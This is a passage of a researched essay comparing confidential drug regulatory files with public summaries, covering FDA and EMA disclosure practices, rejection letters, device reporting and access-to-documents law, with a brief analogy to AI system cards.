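# Confidential regulatory files and public summaries, from drug approval to AI oversight

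## What the regulator sees and what the public sees

In most countries a company may not sell a new medicine until a government agency has judged that the medicine works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. The company gives the agency its evidence, including detailed results, methods and, in some countries, the records of individual patients. The agency reads this regulatory file, or dossier, in confidence. Doctors, patients and other scientists get a public summary, which here means any shorter account of the file or the decision that anyone can read.

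Developers of the most advanced AI systems now give governments and a few chosen testers more information about the dangers of those systems than they publish. Drug regulation has worked this way for decades, and outsiders have several times obtained the confidential material and compared it with what was published. Those comparisons are some of the best evidence on how far readers can trust a public summary when they cannot see the full file.

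### One ordinary approval

On 30 January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Journavx (suzetrigine), a non-opioid tablet made by Vertex Pharmaceuticals for moderate to severe acute pain in adults. The FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots*, web pages for consumers about the trials behind new drugs, reports 2,447 patients in three trials at 46 American sites.

The first trial enrolled patients who had just had skin and fat removed from the abdomen, and the second enrolled patients who had just had bunion surgery. Both trials randomly assigned patients to 48 hours of suzetrigine, a placebo, or a combination of the opioid hydrocodone with acetaminophen. Neither patients nor staff knew which treatment each patient was getting. The third trial assessed only safety, and all 256 patients knew they were taking suzetrigine.

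Patients rated their pain from 0 to 10. For each reading, the analysts multiplied the drop in pain since the start by the hours since the previous reading, then added up the results over 48 hours. A patient whose pain stayed two points below its starting level the whole time would score 96. After abdominal surgery, the average score was 118.4 on suzetrigine and 70.1 on placebo; after bunion surgery, it was 99.9 and 70.6. Averaged over the 48 hours, suzetrigine reduced pain by about one point more than placebo after abdominal surgery and about 0.6 of a point more after bunion surgery. The opioid combination averaged 111.8 after abdominal surgery, slightly worse than suzetrigine, and 120.1 after bunion surgery, which was much better.

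The FDA's page is detailed for one aimed at consumers, and it also describes some limits of the evidence. Only 20 of the 1,118 patients in the first trial were men, so nobody could work out whether the drug acts differently in men and women.

But the page omits how the analysis handled ibuprofen. Every patient could take it as rescue medication if the trial drug was not enough, and the next pain score would then reflect both drugs. An analyst can keep that score as recorded or replace it with an estimate of what it would have been without the ibuprofen, which statisticians call imputation. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American body that assesses whether drugs are worth their price, had the same problem. In the public comments that ICER (2025) released, Vertex recounts that the institute was uncertain about the drug's efficacy because no data on the use of rescue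 medication were public, and that it wanted to know how Vertex had imputed the scores. Vertex replied that suzetrigine was effective with and without imputation.

That may well be right about placebo, but the comparison with the opioid is less straightforward. *Clinical Efficacy and Safety Profile of Suzetrigine*, a review of the published evidence, reports that the opioid combination did better than suzetrigine after bunion surgery in the imputed analysis, but that the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included treatment with ibuprofen. Many surgeons would want to know whether suzetrigine is as good as what they prescribe now, and the answer depends on an analytical choice that readers of the FDA's page would not know about.

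Vertex had the raw data all along and the FDA had the file, while the public had the consumer page and the label, the official instructions for prescribers. The FDA's *JOURNAVX (suzetrigine) tablets, for oral use* (2025), which is the label, opens with a summary and a notice that this summary leaves out information a prescriber needs. The journal report of the two main trials came later, and NEJM Journal Watch, a digest service for physicians, covered it as the newly published results of studies that had already led to approval.

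### File, review and summary

The core of a drug file is a set of clinical study reports, one for each trial. The Global Health Training Centre's glossary defines such a report as a single document that fully integrates the clinical and statistical description of a trial with its analyses. Companies have written these reports to an international template since 1995. According to ECRIN's summary, *ICH E3 guideline on Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports*, the template is meant to produce a complete and unambiguous report with enough detail for a regulator to replicate the key analyses. *Benefits and harms of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines*, which compares study reports with published accounts of the same trials, gives the average length of a study report as about 2,000 pages.

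A journal article covers the same trial as a study report in perhaps a dozen pages, and it leaves out more than padding. *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes* examined 101 trials that had study reports and found that the reports contained substantial extra information on outcomes that matter to patients, even when the trial also had a journal article, a public registry entry, or both.

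Study reports are based on individual participant data, the records of each person in a trial, which others can use to recompute the results. The FDA is unusually demanding about these data. Companies give it complete data sets for the trials that matter most to a decision, as Morten and Kapczynski (2021) explain in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted*. Both are law professors who have gone to court and to the agency to get such data released. Independent researchers rarely get to work with the data.

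The regulator's review, an assessment written by the agency's own staff, sits between the file and the summary. It is easy to confuse with a company's summary, since both are shorter accounts of the same trials and both may be public. But the company has money at stake, while the agency's reviewers had the file and could redo the company's calculations. According to Morten and Kapczynski, the FDA's published reviews have included details of trial plans that never appeared in a journal, side-by-side comparisons of the agency's analysis and the company's, and each reviewer's or team's opinion on whether to approve the drug.

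Neither the file nor the review is fully reliable, though. *Bias, Spin, and Misreporting*, a commentary on access to trial documents, points out that companies prepare their submissions after they have analysed the data, so selective reporting can affect the file itself. The reviews on the FDA's website vary in content, and the agency often removes passages before releasing them.

### Why the evidence stayed inside

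The file exists because companies must prove that a drug is safe and works before they can sell it. The United States adopted this rule in steps, mostly after disasters. The AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied the FDA as a possible model for AI oversight, traces these steps. A 1906 law dealt with labels. In 1938, after a poisonous elixir of the drug sulfanilamide had killed more than a hundred people, Congress barred companies from marketing a drug until they had applied to the FDA with proof of its safety. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress also required proof that the drug works. Each step gave the agency more evidence, but Congress waited until 2007 to order the FDA to share the analysis behind its approvals and companies to share some of their own data.

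Companies must give regulators evidence about a product before they can sell it, and they have always had a commercial reason for wanting that evidence kept confidential. Trials cost many millions of dollars, and a rival who could read the results might use them to get its own version approved elsewhere. Executives of Johnson & Johnson and two other manufacturers told Congress in 1984 that the data "may be of significant value to foreign competitors" (Morten, 2026, *The Second Patent Bargain*). Regulators call such material commercially confidential information and withhold it because its release could harm the company's competitive position.

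The consumer group Public Citizen disagreed at the same hearings. It argued that once the FDA has approved a patented drug, the data have no commercial value, because patents keep copies off the market and generic manufacturers don't need the data after the patents expire. That argument covers competition at home but not the foreign rival. Morten replies that a regulator can forbid anyone to resubmit released data to another regulator, as Canada and the European Union do. If such bans work, the commercial case for secrecy is strong for a manufacturing recipe but rather weak for a table of side effects in a drug already on sale. The case is stronger for drugs still awaiting approval, as Morten and Kapczynski concede.

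Patient privacy is a separate reason for confidentiality. A record with an age, a hospital and a rare diagnosis can identify a patient even without a name. That is a good reason to guard individual participant data, and Morten and Kapczynski would release the most sensitive data only to researchers who sign an agreement on how they will use it. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold a trial's plan or its average results, which don't identify anyone.

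Some of the secrecy is due to workload. Morten examined why the FDA has read its disclosure duties so narrowly and found mainly a reluctance to take on new work, not a conspiracy. In 1983 the agency was already receiving more than 39,000 document requests a year.

Whatever the reasons for confidentiality, it can do grave harm. *Transparency of Regulatory Data across the European Medicines Agency, Health Canada* (Egilman, Kapczynski and colleagues, 2021) cites the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) as a case in which it concealed important information about a drug. Independent researchers later found signs of the drug's heart risks in data that the FDA had held for nearly three and a half years before the drug left the market. Academics at Stanford, Johns Hopkins and University College London are still seeking unpublished safety data on another drug, the Alzheimer's treatment lecanemab, which may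 have caused deaths through brain swelling and bleeding. According to Morten, neither the FDA nor the manufacturer, Eisai, has agreed to share the data.

### The same split in AI

Morten and Kapczynski expected their argument to be useful to regulators of other complicated products, and named artificial intelligence as one. In AI, the relevant products are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Before releasing one, a developer typically runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause serious harm, for instance by guiding someone with little training through the production of a pathogen, or by breaking into a computer network. The developer releases the model with a system card, a safety document that describes the developer's tests, gives some of the results and states its conclusions.

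Even a thorough system card is closer to a company's summary than to a regulator's review. The developer keeps the fuller record and shares some of it with government bodies or outside evaluators, under rules that differ from place to place.

Developers have the usual commercial reasons to withhold information, such as keeping their training methods from rivals. Unlike Vertex, they also have to consider whether the evidence itself is dangerous. Privacy aside, publishing every pain score from the suzetrigine trials would hurt nobody, but a convincing account of how a model got a novice past the hardest step in making a toxin has to include that step. The test questions can be hazardous too, and publishing even harmless ones may ruin the test, since later models can learn the answers in training. When a passage is missing from a system card, outside readers therefore can't tell whether it was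 dangerous, valuable or merely embarrassing.

### Five checks

Someone who has only the public summary, of a drug or of an AI model, may want to check five different things.

1. Completeness: is all the evidence there? Of 24 antidepressant trials that the FDA considered negative, 16 never appeared in a journal, according to a 2008 comparison that Morten and Kapczynski cite.
2. Faithfulness: does the summary match the file? A journal article called the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) "generally well tolerated and effective" in young patients, although every outcome that the trial had planned to measure came out negative.
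3. Calculation: can someone else recompute the numbers? Researchers who obtained individual participant data from 33 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) found a higher risk of heart attack than earlier summaries had shown.
4. New test: can someone run the test again? Later trials of muscular dystrophy drugs from the company Sarepta failed to confirm any measurable benefit, as Morten notes, though the drugs kept their approval.
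5. Judgement: does the decision follow from the evidence? In 2005 independent reviewers spotted a heart risk in the diabetes drug muraglitazar that the FDA and its advisers had missed, and so helped to prevent its approval.

It matters to keep these apart because they need different materials. Completeness requires a list of every trial, ideally one drawn up before the results were in. The United States has a public registry for this, but Morten and Kapczynski report that only about two-thirds of completed trials had posted results there as of 2019. To check faithfulness, a reader needs the study report and the original trial plan; the paroxetine article would have looked fine to anyone who didn't know which outcomes the investigators had picked in advance. Calculation requires the participant data, or at least a full account of how the analysts treated awkward cases, which ICER lacked for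 suzetrigine.

Only a new test can be done without the file. A hospital with money, tablets and a few hundred consenting bunion patients could repeat Vertex's second trial without asking Vertex for any documents. The repeat would take time, and patients would meanwhile be taking the drug based on the first result.

Judgement depends on the other four and can still be wrong when all of them are sound. Two people can accept every figure on the FDA's page about suzetrigine and still disagree over whether reducing pain by one point on a scale of ten is enough.

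## How a company's file becomes a public summary

The FDA could see how Vertex had handled ibuprofen in the suzetrigine trials, but readers of the agency's consumer page could not. Companies set out their rules for handling such data in a statistical analysis plan, which they send to the agency with the study report. Details like this are lost somewhere between the company's application and the agency's website.

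### What goes in

Companies organise drug applications for American, European and Japanese regulators in the same format, the Common Technical Document, which has five modules. Module 1 holds forms, the proposed label and other papers that differ between regions. Module 2 holds the company's summaries of modules 3 to 5. Module 3 describes how the company makes the drug and checks its quality, and module 4 covers laboratory and animal studies. Module 5 holds the clinical study reports, with the trial protocols and analysis plans as appendices.

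The company writes the first summary of the evidence and includes it in the file, where the regulator can check it against the other modules.

At the FDA, module 5 also includes the patient-level datasets. One set of tables closely follows what the investigators recorded, and another arranges the same information for analysis. If a row gives the time a patient took ibuprofen, an FDA statistician can try a different rule from the company's for handling the next pain score. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, has traditionally worked from the study reports. In 2022 it began a pilot to test whether having the patient data would improve its reviews.

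### What the reviewers do

The FDA first takes up to 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency sends the company a refuse-to-file letter, which it does not publish at the time. Otherwise, a team of physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists, toxicologists and chemists reviews the application. For a drug with a new active ingredient, they normally aim to finish within another ten months, or six if the drug has priority, as suzetrigine did.

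The statisticians rerun the company's main analyses and try alternatives. The physicians review deaths and serious side effects, sometimes patient by patient. When something looks odd, they send the company a question, and the answer may include a new analysis, so the file keeps growing during the review. Inspectors also visit some trial sites and compare hospital records with the data the company submitted, because rerunning an analysis on the company's dataset reproduces any errors in it. For some drugs, the FDA also asks a committee of outside experts for advice, usually in public.

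At the EMA, teams from two member countries lead the assessment, and a committee with members from every EU country sends the company joint lists of questions. The committee then recommends approval or refusal to the European Commission, which makes the formal decision.

### What comes out

After approving a drug, the FDA publishes an approval package that includes the staff's reviews. Under a 2007 law, the agency must publish the package within 30 days of approval if the drug has a new active ingredient, and otherwise within 30 days of the third public request for it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The agency often misses these deadlines. FDA Law Blog's *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (2025) describes a backlog that built up after the agency laid off staff who posted the packages.

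The individual reviews in a package typically contain trial plans, the FDA's own analyses, complete sets of outcomes and side effects, and details of the follow-up studies the agency requires, as Herder, Morten and Doshi note in *Integrated Drug Reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration* (2020). Readers can use this material to check many of a company's public statements, and sometimes to see how much a result depends on an analytical choice. But the package contains neither the full study reports nor the patient data, so an outsider can follow the FDA's recalculation but cannot repeat it.

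The FDA's drug centre also stopped routinely posting the minutes of its mid-review and late-review meetings with companies, along with some correspondence, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Streamlined Drug Approval Packages Shine Less Light On Sponsor Interactions*. The centre said it wanted to publish the most scientifically meaningful documents on time.

Few doctors will read even the public version of the file. A typical FDA review runs to hundreds of pages of technical language, according to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, and most of its content never reaches the label.

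The European counterpart is the European public assessment report. It contains the official product information, a plain-language overview, and the committee's scientific assessment, from which the EMA removes commercially confidential passages. If committee members voted against the majority, their reasons appear at the end. The two lead teams' separate first assessments and the patient data stay private, and the EMA releases study reports under a different policy. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* notes that, unlike the American package, European reports also cover drugs that the regulator turned down.

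### One review instead of several

For years the most useful part of the FDA's package was a set of separate reviews. The physician wrote one and the statistician another, so readers could see where they disagreed. In June 2019 the agency announced that the team would instead write a single integrated review. According to FDA documents, it made the change because the old reviews repeated one another and did little to make the disciplines work together, and because reviewers wanted to spend less time on formatting.

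FDA's *New Drugs Regulatory Program Modernization* describes the new document, which the agency uses for applications including those for new active ingredients. An executive summary gives the decision and the reasons for it. An interdisciplinary assessment then covers the issues the team considers important. The last part contains supporting analyses, plus separate reviews by anyone who still disagrees with the final decision or with significant elements of the first two parts.

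Herder and his co-authors thought the public would lose detail and dissent. Two of them had organised a public comment against the plan, signed by 54 academics and researchers. They also pointed to a gap in the 2007 law. Congress had ordered the FDA to publish reviews and forbidden managers to alter a reviewer's finished work, but it had assumed that individual reviews would exist. When the agency first used the new format, for the HIV drug Dovato, it published no individual reviews because nobody had written any.

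In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration Regarding Approval* (2020), MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues searched all 174 approval packages for new drugs from 2011 to 2015 and found at least one recorded disagreement in 42 of them. In 12 packages, reviewers or managers had disagreed about whether to approve the drug. More often they disagreed about conditions, such as a safety warning or a follow-up study. Most of the disputes they found were between disciplines or with the agency's leadership, the kinds that separate reviews made easy to spot.

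The FDA replies that the new format keeps scientific disagreement in the record. According to the agency's slides, the executive summary describes key disagreements and how the team resolved them, and dissenters can still attach their own reviews. A letter to the journal that had published the critics' article likewise denied that the format evades the duty to publish individual reviews. Doshi, Morten and Herder (2020) responded to that letter in *Integrated Drug Reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration*.

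This answers the fear that the agency would bury an open dissent, but it does less to preserve disagreements that end before the decision. Livornese (2024), a lawyer who uses these documents to work out how the FDA will treat the next application, objects in *CDER Wants YOU to Tell It How to Improve the Integrated Review* that only people who still disagree get a separate review. She adds that everyone else's reasoning may vanish. The slides suggest that some settled disputes do appear, but the team decides which ones are "key" and describes them jointly. The FDA policy on differences of opinion also asks staff to strive for "alignment", defined as supporting a decision without necessarily agreeing with it. There may therefore be little record of the doubts of a statistician who goes along with the team.

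Livornese also makes a more practical complaint, that the integrated version often gives the result of an analysis without the working. She and her colleagues have found mathematical errors in FDA reviews. She proposes publishing the individual reviews alongside the integrated one. That would take little extra work if reviewers still wrote them, but the new process was partly meant to spare them from doing so.

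The packages MacGregor and colleagues searched all predate the change. Repeating their search on integrated reviews would show whether recorded disagreement has fallen, although a fall could also mean that teams now settle more disputes early.

### Devices

Medical devices usually come with much less public evidence than drugs. The FDA asks for clinical evidence comparable to a drug's only for the riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves. When it approves one, it publishes a summary of safety and effectiveness data, which covers the laboratory tests, the main clinical study, the side effects and the reasons for approval. The company normally drafts the summary, and FDA staff revise it. The summary is more detailed than many journal articles, but the agency doesn't routinely publish the individual reviewers' memos behind it.

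Far more devices reach the American market through a shorter route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and it can usually do this without a new clinical trial. The company also writes the public 510(k) summary, often a few pages that compare the two devices and list the bench tests. It may instead promise to send safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks.

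In the EU, manufacturers of implants and other devices in the highest risk class must write a summary of safety and clinical performance. It covers the clinical evidence, the remaining risks and the alternative treatments, with a section for patients where relevant. A notified body, one of the organisations that certify devices for the European market, checks the text. The summary gives readers more information than a 510(k) summary does, but it is still the manufacturer's own account.

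After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve it, and the agency puts individual reports in a public database called MAUDE. From the late 1990s, however, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead. These were called alternative summary reports, and the agency did not include them in MAUDE.

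In March 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into this internal system since 2016. For example, the public database contained 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the internal one contained nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. The FDA ended the programme that year and released the old data, about 5.7 million reports going back to 1999.

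The FDA had a sensible reason for accepting summaries, since its staff learn little from yet another separate report of a familiar fault. Its staff could see both sets of numbers, but a surgeon who looked up staplers in MAUDE saw only the smaller set and had every reason to think it was complete. Under a successor programme, manufacturers can still combine many malfunctions into one report, but the FDA now includes these combined reports in the public database.

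### Rejection letters

All these American documents concern products that reached the market. When the FDA decides not to approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies and may suggest how to fix them. Until 2025 the agency kept such a letter confidential unless it later approved the drug, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's press release, if there was one.

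Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, and five colleagues were able to compare the agency's letters declining to approve drugs with the companies' press releases. Their study, *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), covered all 61 applications for which the agency's drug centre first issued such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. Karst and Torrente note in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (2015) that 48 of these were for conventional drugs and 13 for biologics, medicines made from living cells or organisms. The researchers split every letter and press release into single statements, sorted these into 64 narrow topics and looked for matches.

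| What the FDA's letters contained | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new safety or efficacy trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting higher death rates in treated patients | 7 | 1 |

For 11 of the letters the company issued no press release at all, and another 13 press releases matched nothing in the letter.

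The omissions in the last two rows are more telling, and harder to excuse, than the 14 percent figure that people quote. Any company would score badly on that figure, because a press release is short and the count gives minor and grave deficiencies the same weight. But a company that mentions a rejection without saying that the FDA wants another trial withholds what an investor most needs to know, and a higher death rate matters to anyone who took the drug in a trial.

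The study measured omissions, but in July 2025 the FDA cited it to support a statement that companies "often misrepresent" the reasons for a rejection, which slightly overstates the finding. The authors were also agency staff who favoured disclosure, and nobody outside the agency could recheck their matching because the letters were secret.

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing the letters. Companies objected that the letters contained confidential information about unapproved drugs, and the agency did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, also considered publishing them but decided against it. He said the obstacle was the staff time that redaction would take, not industry's objections, according to *An Incomplete Response*, a guest column in Life Science Leader by the head of an advocacy group that wants the releases to continue.

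The policy changed in July 2025, when the FDA put more than 200 letters in a searchable database under the slogan "radical transparency". Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that all the letters concerned products the agency had since approved, and DLA Piper found that about 89 percent were already public in approval packages. A larger change followed in September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly after sending them.

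Since then the agency has stopped and restarted the releases. It paused them in April 2026 after lawyers for an unnamed manufacturer filed a petition. It confirmed the pause in July but posted 14 more letters within days (Fierce Biotech, *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*). In October, FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) restated the agency's commitment. On 12 November, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported an apparent new pause.

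Yet the FDA has since posted two prominent letters from that same month. One went to Summit Therapeutics about a lung cancer drug, the other to Capricor Therapeutics about a cell therapy for muscular dystrophy. Summit had announced that the agency wanted a statistically significant survival benefit, and had added that no approved treatment in this setting had shown one. *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) advises companies to write such announcements assuming that investors will soon read the letter itself.

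As of early December 2026, the FDA is publishing at least some new complete response letters, but the legal basis for doing so is shaky. According to Jungman's *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* (2025), one of the agency's own regulations forbids it to disclose even that an application exists before approval. In July, BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) reported that the government planned to propose a rule in October that would expressly allow the releases.

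The published letters also have gaps. The FDA names the company but removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details. According to *Complete Response Letters*, the FDA page that hosts the database, staff assess each letter independently, but it is unclear how they decide what to remove. According to the petition, they had left confidential details in, while BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* notes that the deletions give companies some room in how they describe a rejection. Minutes of meetings between the company and the FDA also remain private, so if a letter tells a company to run another trial, outsiders can't see whether the FDA had already asked for that trial years earlier.

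## The law that keeps regulatory files confidential

The regulation that complicates the FDA's release of rejection letters is part of a larger body of law, most of which favours disclosure by default. When a company sends its file to a government agency, the agency's copy becomes a government record. The United States, the European Union and Canada all let people request such records but make exceptions for business information. Whether an outsider can read a study report depends mainly on how agencies and courts interpret those exceptions.

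### The American exemption

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential". In 1983, in a suit by Public Citizen's health research group over data on artificial eye lenses, a federal appeals court limited trade secrets to things like formulas and manufacturing processes. Trial results don't fit that definition, so to withhold them the FDA has to show that they are confidential commercial information.

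Congress did not define "confidential". For decades courts relied mainly on a 1974 test, under which information was confidential if disclosure was likely to cause "substantial harm to the competitive position" of the company, according to Greenberg Traurig's *US Supreme Court Broadens FOIA Exemption 4 for Confidential Materials*. In the eye lens case this meant showing actual competition and a likelihood of substantial competitive injury, according to midpage's *Argus Leader Media v. Food Marketing Institute* (2018). That required an explanation of what a rival could do with the data.

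The Supreme Court dropped this test in 2019. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps every year. According to midpage's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the trial court expected no substantial competitive harm and ordered the release, and an appeals court agreed. A grocers' trade association then took the case to the Supreme Court and won 6–3. Under the new rule, described in SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

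Drug companies can easily meet the new test. They routinely keep study reports private, and the FDA promises in its regulations to protect confidential commercial information. A company now qualifies largely by keeping its own reports secret, which seems a poor way to decide what the public may know about a drug's side effects.

Part of the old harm test survives in a 2016 amendment, which lets an agency withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids the release. The journalist Charles Seife relied on this amendment when he sought redacted passages about Sarepta's muscular dystrophy drug eteplirsen. In 2022 a federal appeals court agreed that the FDA had to foresee harm to Sarepta's commercial interests, but let the redactions stand because it accepted that rivals could use the material.

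American courts do not weigh that harm against the benefit to patients. Public Citizen asked for this in a later case about trials of drugs that a company had abandoned. It argued that publishing the results would stop other companies from repeating dangerous experiments on people. In 1999 the appeals court replied that Congress had already weighed these interests when it wrote the exemption.

Exemption 4 by itself only permits an agency to withhold a document. The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless some other law authorises it, and offenders can lose their jobs and spend up to a year in prison. Courts have generally treated the two laws as covering much the same material, so the Argus Leader ruling probably also reduced what FDA officials may release on their own initiative. A properly made regulation can provide that authorisation,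 which is why the planned rule on rejection letters matters.

Under the FDA's existing regulations, what the agency discloses depends mostly on the stage an application has reached. The FDA may not confirm that an application exists until it is approved, unless the company has already made the application public. After approval, the agency releases its staff's reviews, and the full data come later, if at all. A 1984 law requires the FDA to release the full data on request once it could approve a generic version, unless there are "extraordinary circumstances". Secrecy would then expire much as a patent does, but Morten found that the FDA has read its disclosure duties narrowly.

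### The European test

The EU's general law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, also applies to the EMA. An EU body must refuse to release a document if doing so would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is "an overriding public interest in disclosure". If the exception covers only some passages, the body must release the rest.

The leading case concerns Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy made by PTC Therapeutics. The EMA's committee first advised against approval, then changed its mind after a re-examination, and in July 2014 the drug received a conditional authorisation, which requires the company to supply more data later. A year later another drug company, whose name is not public, asked the EMA for the report of the main trial. PTC wanted the whole report withheld and declined to propose individual redactions. The EMA made its own, removing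 manufacturing batch numbers, laboratory methods, discussions with the FDA about the trial's design, and dates that might identify patients. It decided to release the rest, and PTC sued.

PTC wanted the court to recognise a general presumption of non-disclosure, a rule that lets an EU body refuse access to a whole class of documents without examining each one. The EU courts accept such presumptions for some files, including those of the European Commission's cartel investigations. The General Court (2018), the lower of the EU's two courts, found that no such presumption applies to drug files. It reasoned that competition law restricts who may see a cartel file, while EU drug law contains no such restriction. The EMA had also finished reviewing the application before the request arrived, so releasing the report could not disrupt the review. PTC and its trade association complained that line-by-line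 redaction was extremely burdensome, but the court answered that workload is no reason to refuse access. In the US, workload was Gottlieb's reason for not publishing rejection letters.

In January 2020 the Court of Justice dismissed, on narrower grounds, PTC's appeal and a parallel one from MSD Animal Health over toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains that a general presumption of confidentiality is optional for an agency, which may always examine the documents one by one. The companies therefore couldn't force the EMA to use one. Because the court did not need to decide whether the EMA could adopt a presumption, access to study reports still depends partly on the agency's own policy.

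The Court also made clear that if a company wants to keep passages confidential, it must, before the EMA decides, identify them and explain concretely how their release would harm its business. PTC had offered only general warnings, and the companies' witness statements came too late to be considered.

Stockebrandt (2020), in *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, calls this duty disproportionate. He argues that a company has so little time to respond to a request that it must classify all its data in advance. That takes real work, but the company knows best which passages are sensitive. The ruling also helped companies because, as Stockebrandt notes, the harm they have to show need not be severe.

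### What rivals could do with the data

PTC argued that its report would give a rival a "road map" for getting a similar drug authorised. Parts of the report were already public, but PTC said the compiled report was worth more than its separate parts.

The General Court was unconvinced because PTC had not shown anything novel in the trial's methods, which followed published guidelines, and the released text did not explain how to make the drug. A rival that read the whole text would still have to develop its own product and run its own trials.

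The court also relied on data exclusivity, a period in which rivals may not use the original company's data to get their own versions approved. This period is normally eight years in the EU and, for a drug with a new active ingredient, five years in the United States. Translarna also had ten years of market exclusivity because it treats a rare disease. With a few exceptions, market exclusivity keeps similar drugs for the same condition off the market. A competitor can read the report during these years but cannot submit it to the EMA in place of its own trials.

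Exclusivity protects the investment without hiding the evidence, and companies value it. According to the European Medicines Agency (2026), eight generic manufacturers went to court over one more year of protection for the multiple sclerosis drug Tecfidera. They won in September 2025, and the Commission and the drug's maker, Biogen, have appealed. American companies usually have both exclusivity and secrecy, which weakens the argument that they need secrecy to recover their costs.

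Exclusivity binds only the regulators of the place that grants it, however, so it doesn't stop a rival from using the data abroad, as manufacturers have long feared. Advocate General Hogan, who advised the Court of Justice in PTC's case, concluded that the lower court had been wrong to find no threat to the company's commercial interests, as LexBlog reported in 2019. The Court did not follow his advice. It accepted that such misuse could happen, but ruled against PTC because the company had given no specifics. A company would have a much better case if it could identify the country where a rival might use the data, the rule that would allow it, and the pages that would help the rival.

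Drug companies that go to court to keep these files secret are at least right that their competitors read them. The pharmaceutical industry made 336 of the 732 requests for documents that the EMA received in 2025, more than any other group. Academics made 137, consultants 86 and the media 11.

The EMA now refuses very few requests outright. In 2025 it closed 475, granted 309 in full or in part, and refused 14, ten of them to protect commercial interests. These figures don't show how much text it removed from the documents it released. Another 421 requests were waiting in a queue, not yet started, so delay is probably a bigger obstacle than the law for many people.

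### Privacy and candour

Study reports can include accounts of individual deaths and side effects, but privacy is a stronger argument for redacting the reports than for refusing to release them. Before publishing trial documents, companies and the EMA estimate the risk that someone could be identified. Some rate the risk as high, medium or low based on the rarity of the disease, the size of the trial and the number of hospitals, while others calculate the probability that a reader could single someone out. In 2025 the EMA did not cite privacy in any of its 14 initial refusals.

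Companies also warn that they will be less candid with regulators if outsiders can read what they submit. PTC said that disclosure would undermine applicants' confidence in the procedure. The General Court replied that openness gives the EMA's decisions more legitimacy, which is true but doesn't fully address the concern about candor. A better answer is that a company must submit its trials to get a drug approved and breaks the law if it hides relevant results.

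That answer works less well for information companies volunteer, such as early questions about how to design a trial. In 1992, the appeals court that hears many American disclosure cases gave volunteered information more protection than information a company had to submit. In a pending European case that raises a similar problem, Teva sued the EMA in December 2024 over the agency's decision to release parts of its scientific advice on the iron medicine Ferrinject without all the redactions Teva wanted. The General Court's president declined to suspend the release, and the court held a hearing in February 2026.

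### Where Europe now draws the line

Unlike in PTC's case, the General Court ruled in favour of confidentiality in a recent case over a covid vaccine. A member of the public had requested documents about further tests that BioNTech had to carry out on Comirnaty after its conditional authorisation. The EMA released them with redactions, which the court upheld in November 2025. According to ALTIUS's *EU General Court* (2026), the redacted passages contained highly technical test results on the active substance and the finished vaccine. The judges read the unredacted documents and agreed that competitors could use the results to save money and effort.

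The two rulings are compatible because PTC's report described patients' results in a trial of conventional design, while BioNTech's figures came from its know-how in a new technology.

The requester also invoked the overriding public interest, but the court rejected the argument because general concern about vaccine safety didn't prove that disclosing these particular passages would serve the public. That is hard to prove without having read the passages, though the court noted that the EMA had already released most of the relevant information and its conclusions. The override had no effect in PTC's case either, because the court found nothing confidential in the text the EMA meant to release and so had no need to weigh confidentiality against the public interest. The requester in the Comirnaty case appealed in January 2026.

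Biohaven withdrew its application for the drug Dazluma and sued in December 2025 to keep the EMA's entire report on it confidential while patent proceedings continue. The argument is new, and the claim is more modest than PTC's because the secrecy would be temporary, but patent disputes can last for years.

In other cases, courts have ruled against institutions that withheld documents. In 2024 the General Court found that the Commission had released too little of its contracts for covid vaccines, and in June 2026 an adviser to the Court of Justice proposed upholding those judgments, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026). The Commission also lost a case over pesticide documents in March 2026, Eccles and Brzeziński (2026) reported in *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access*.

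### Canada's exception for health researchers

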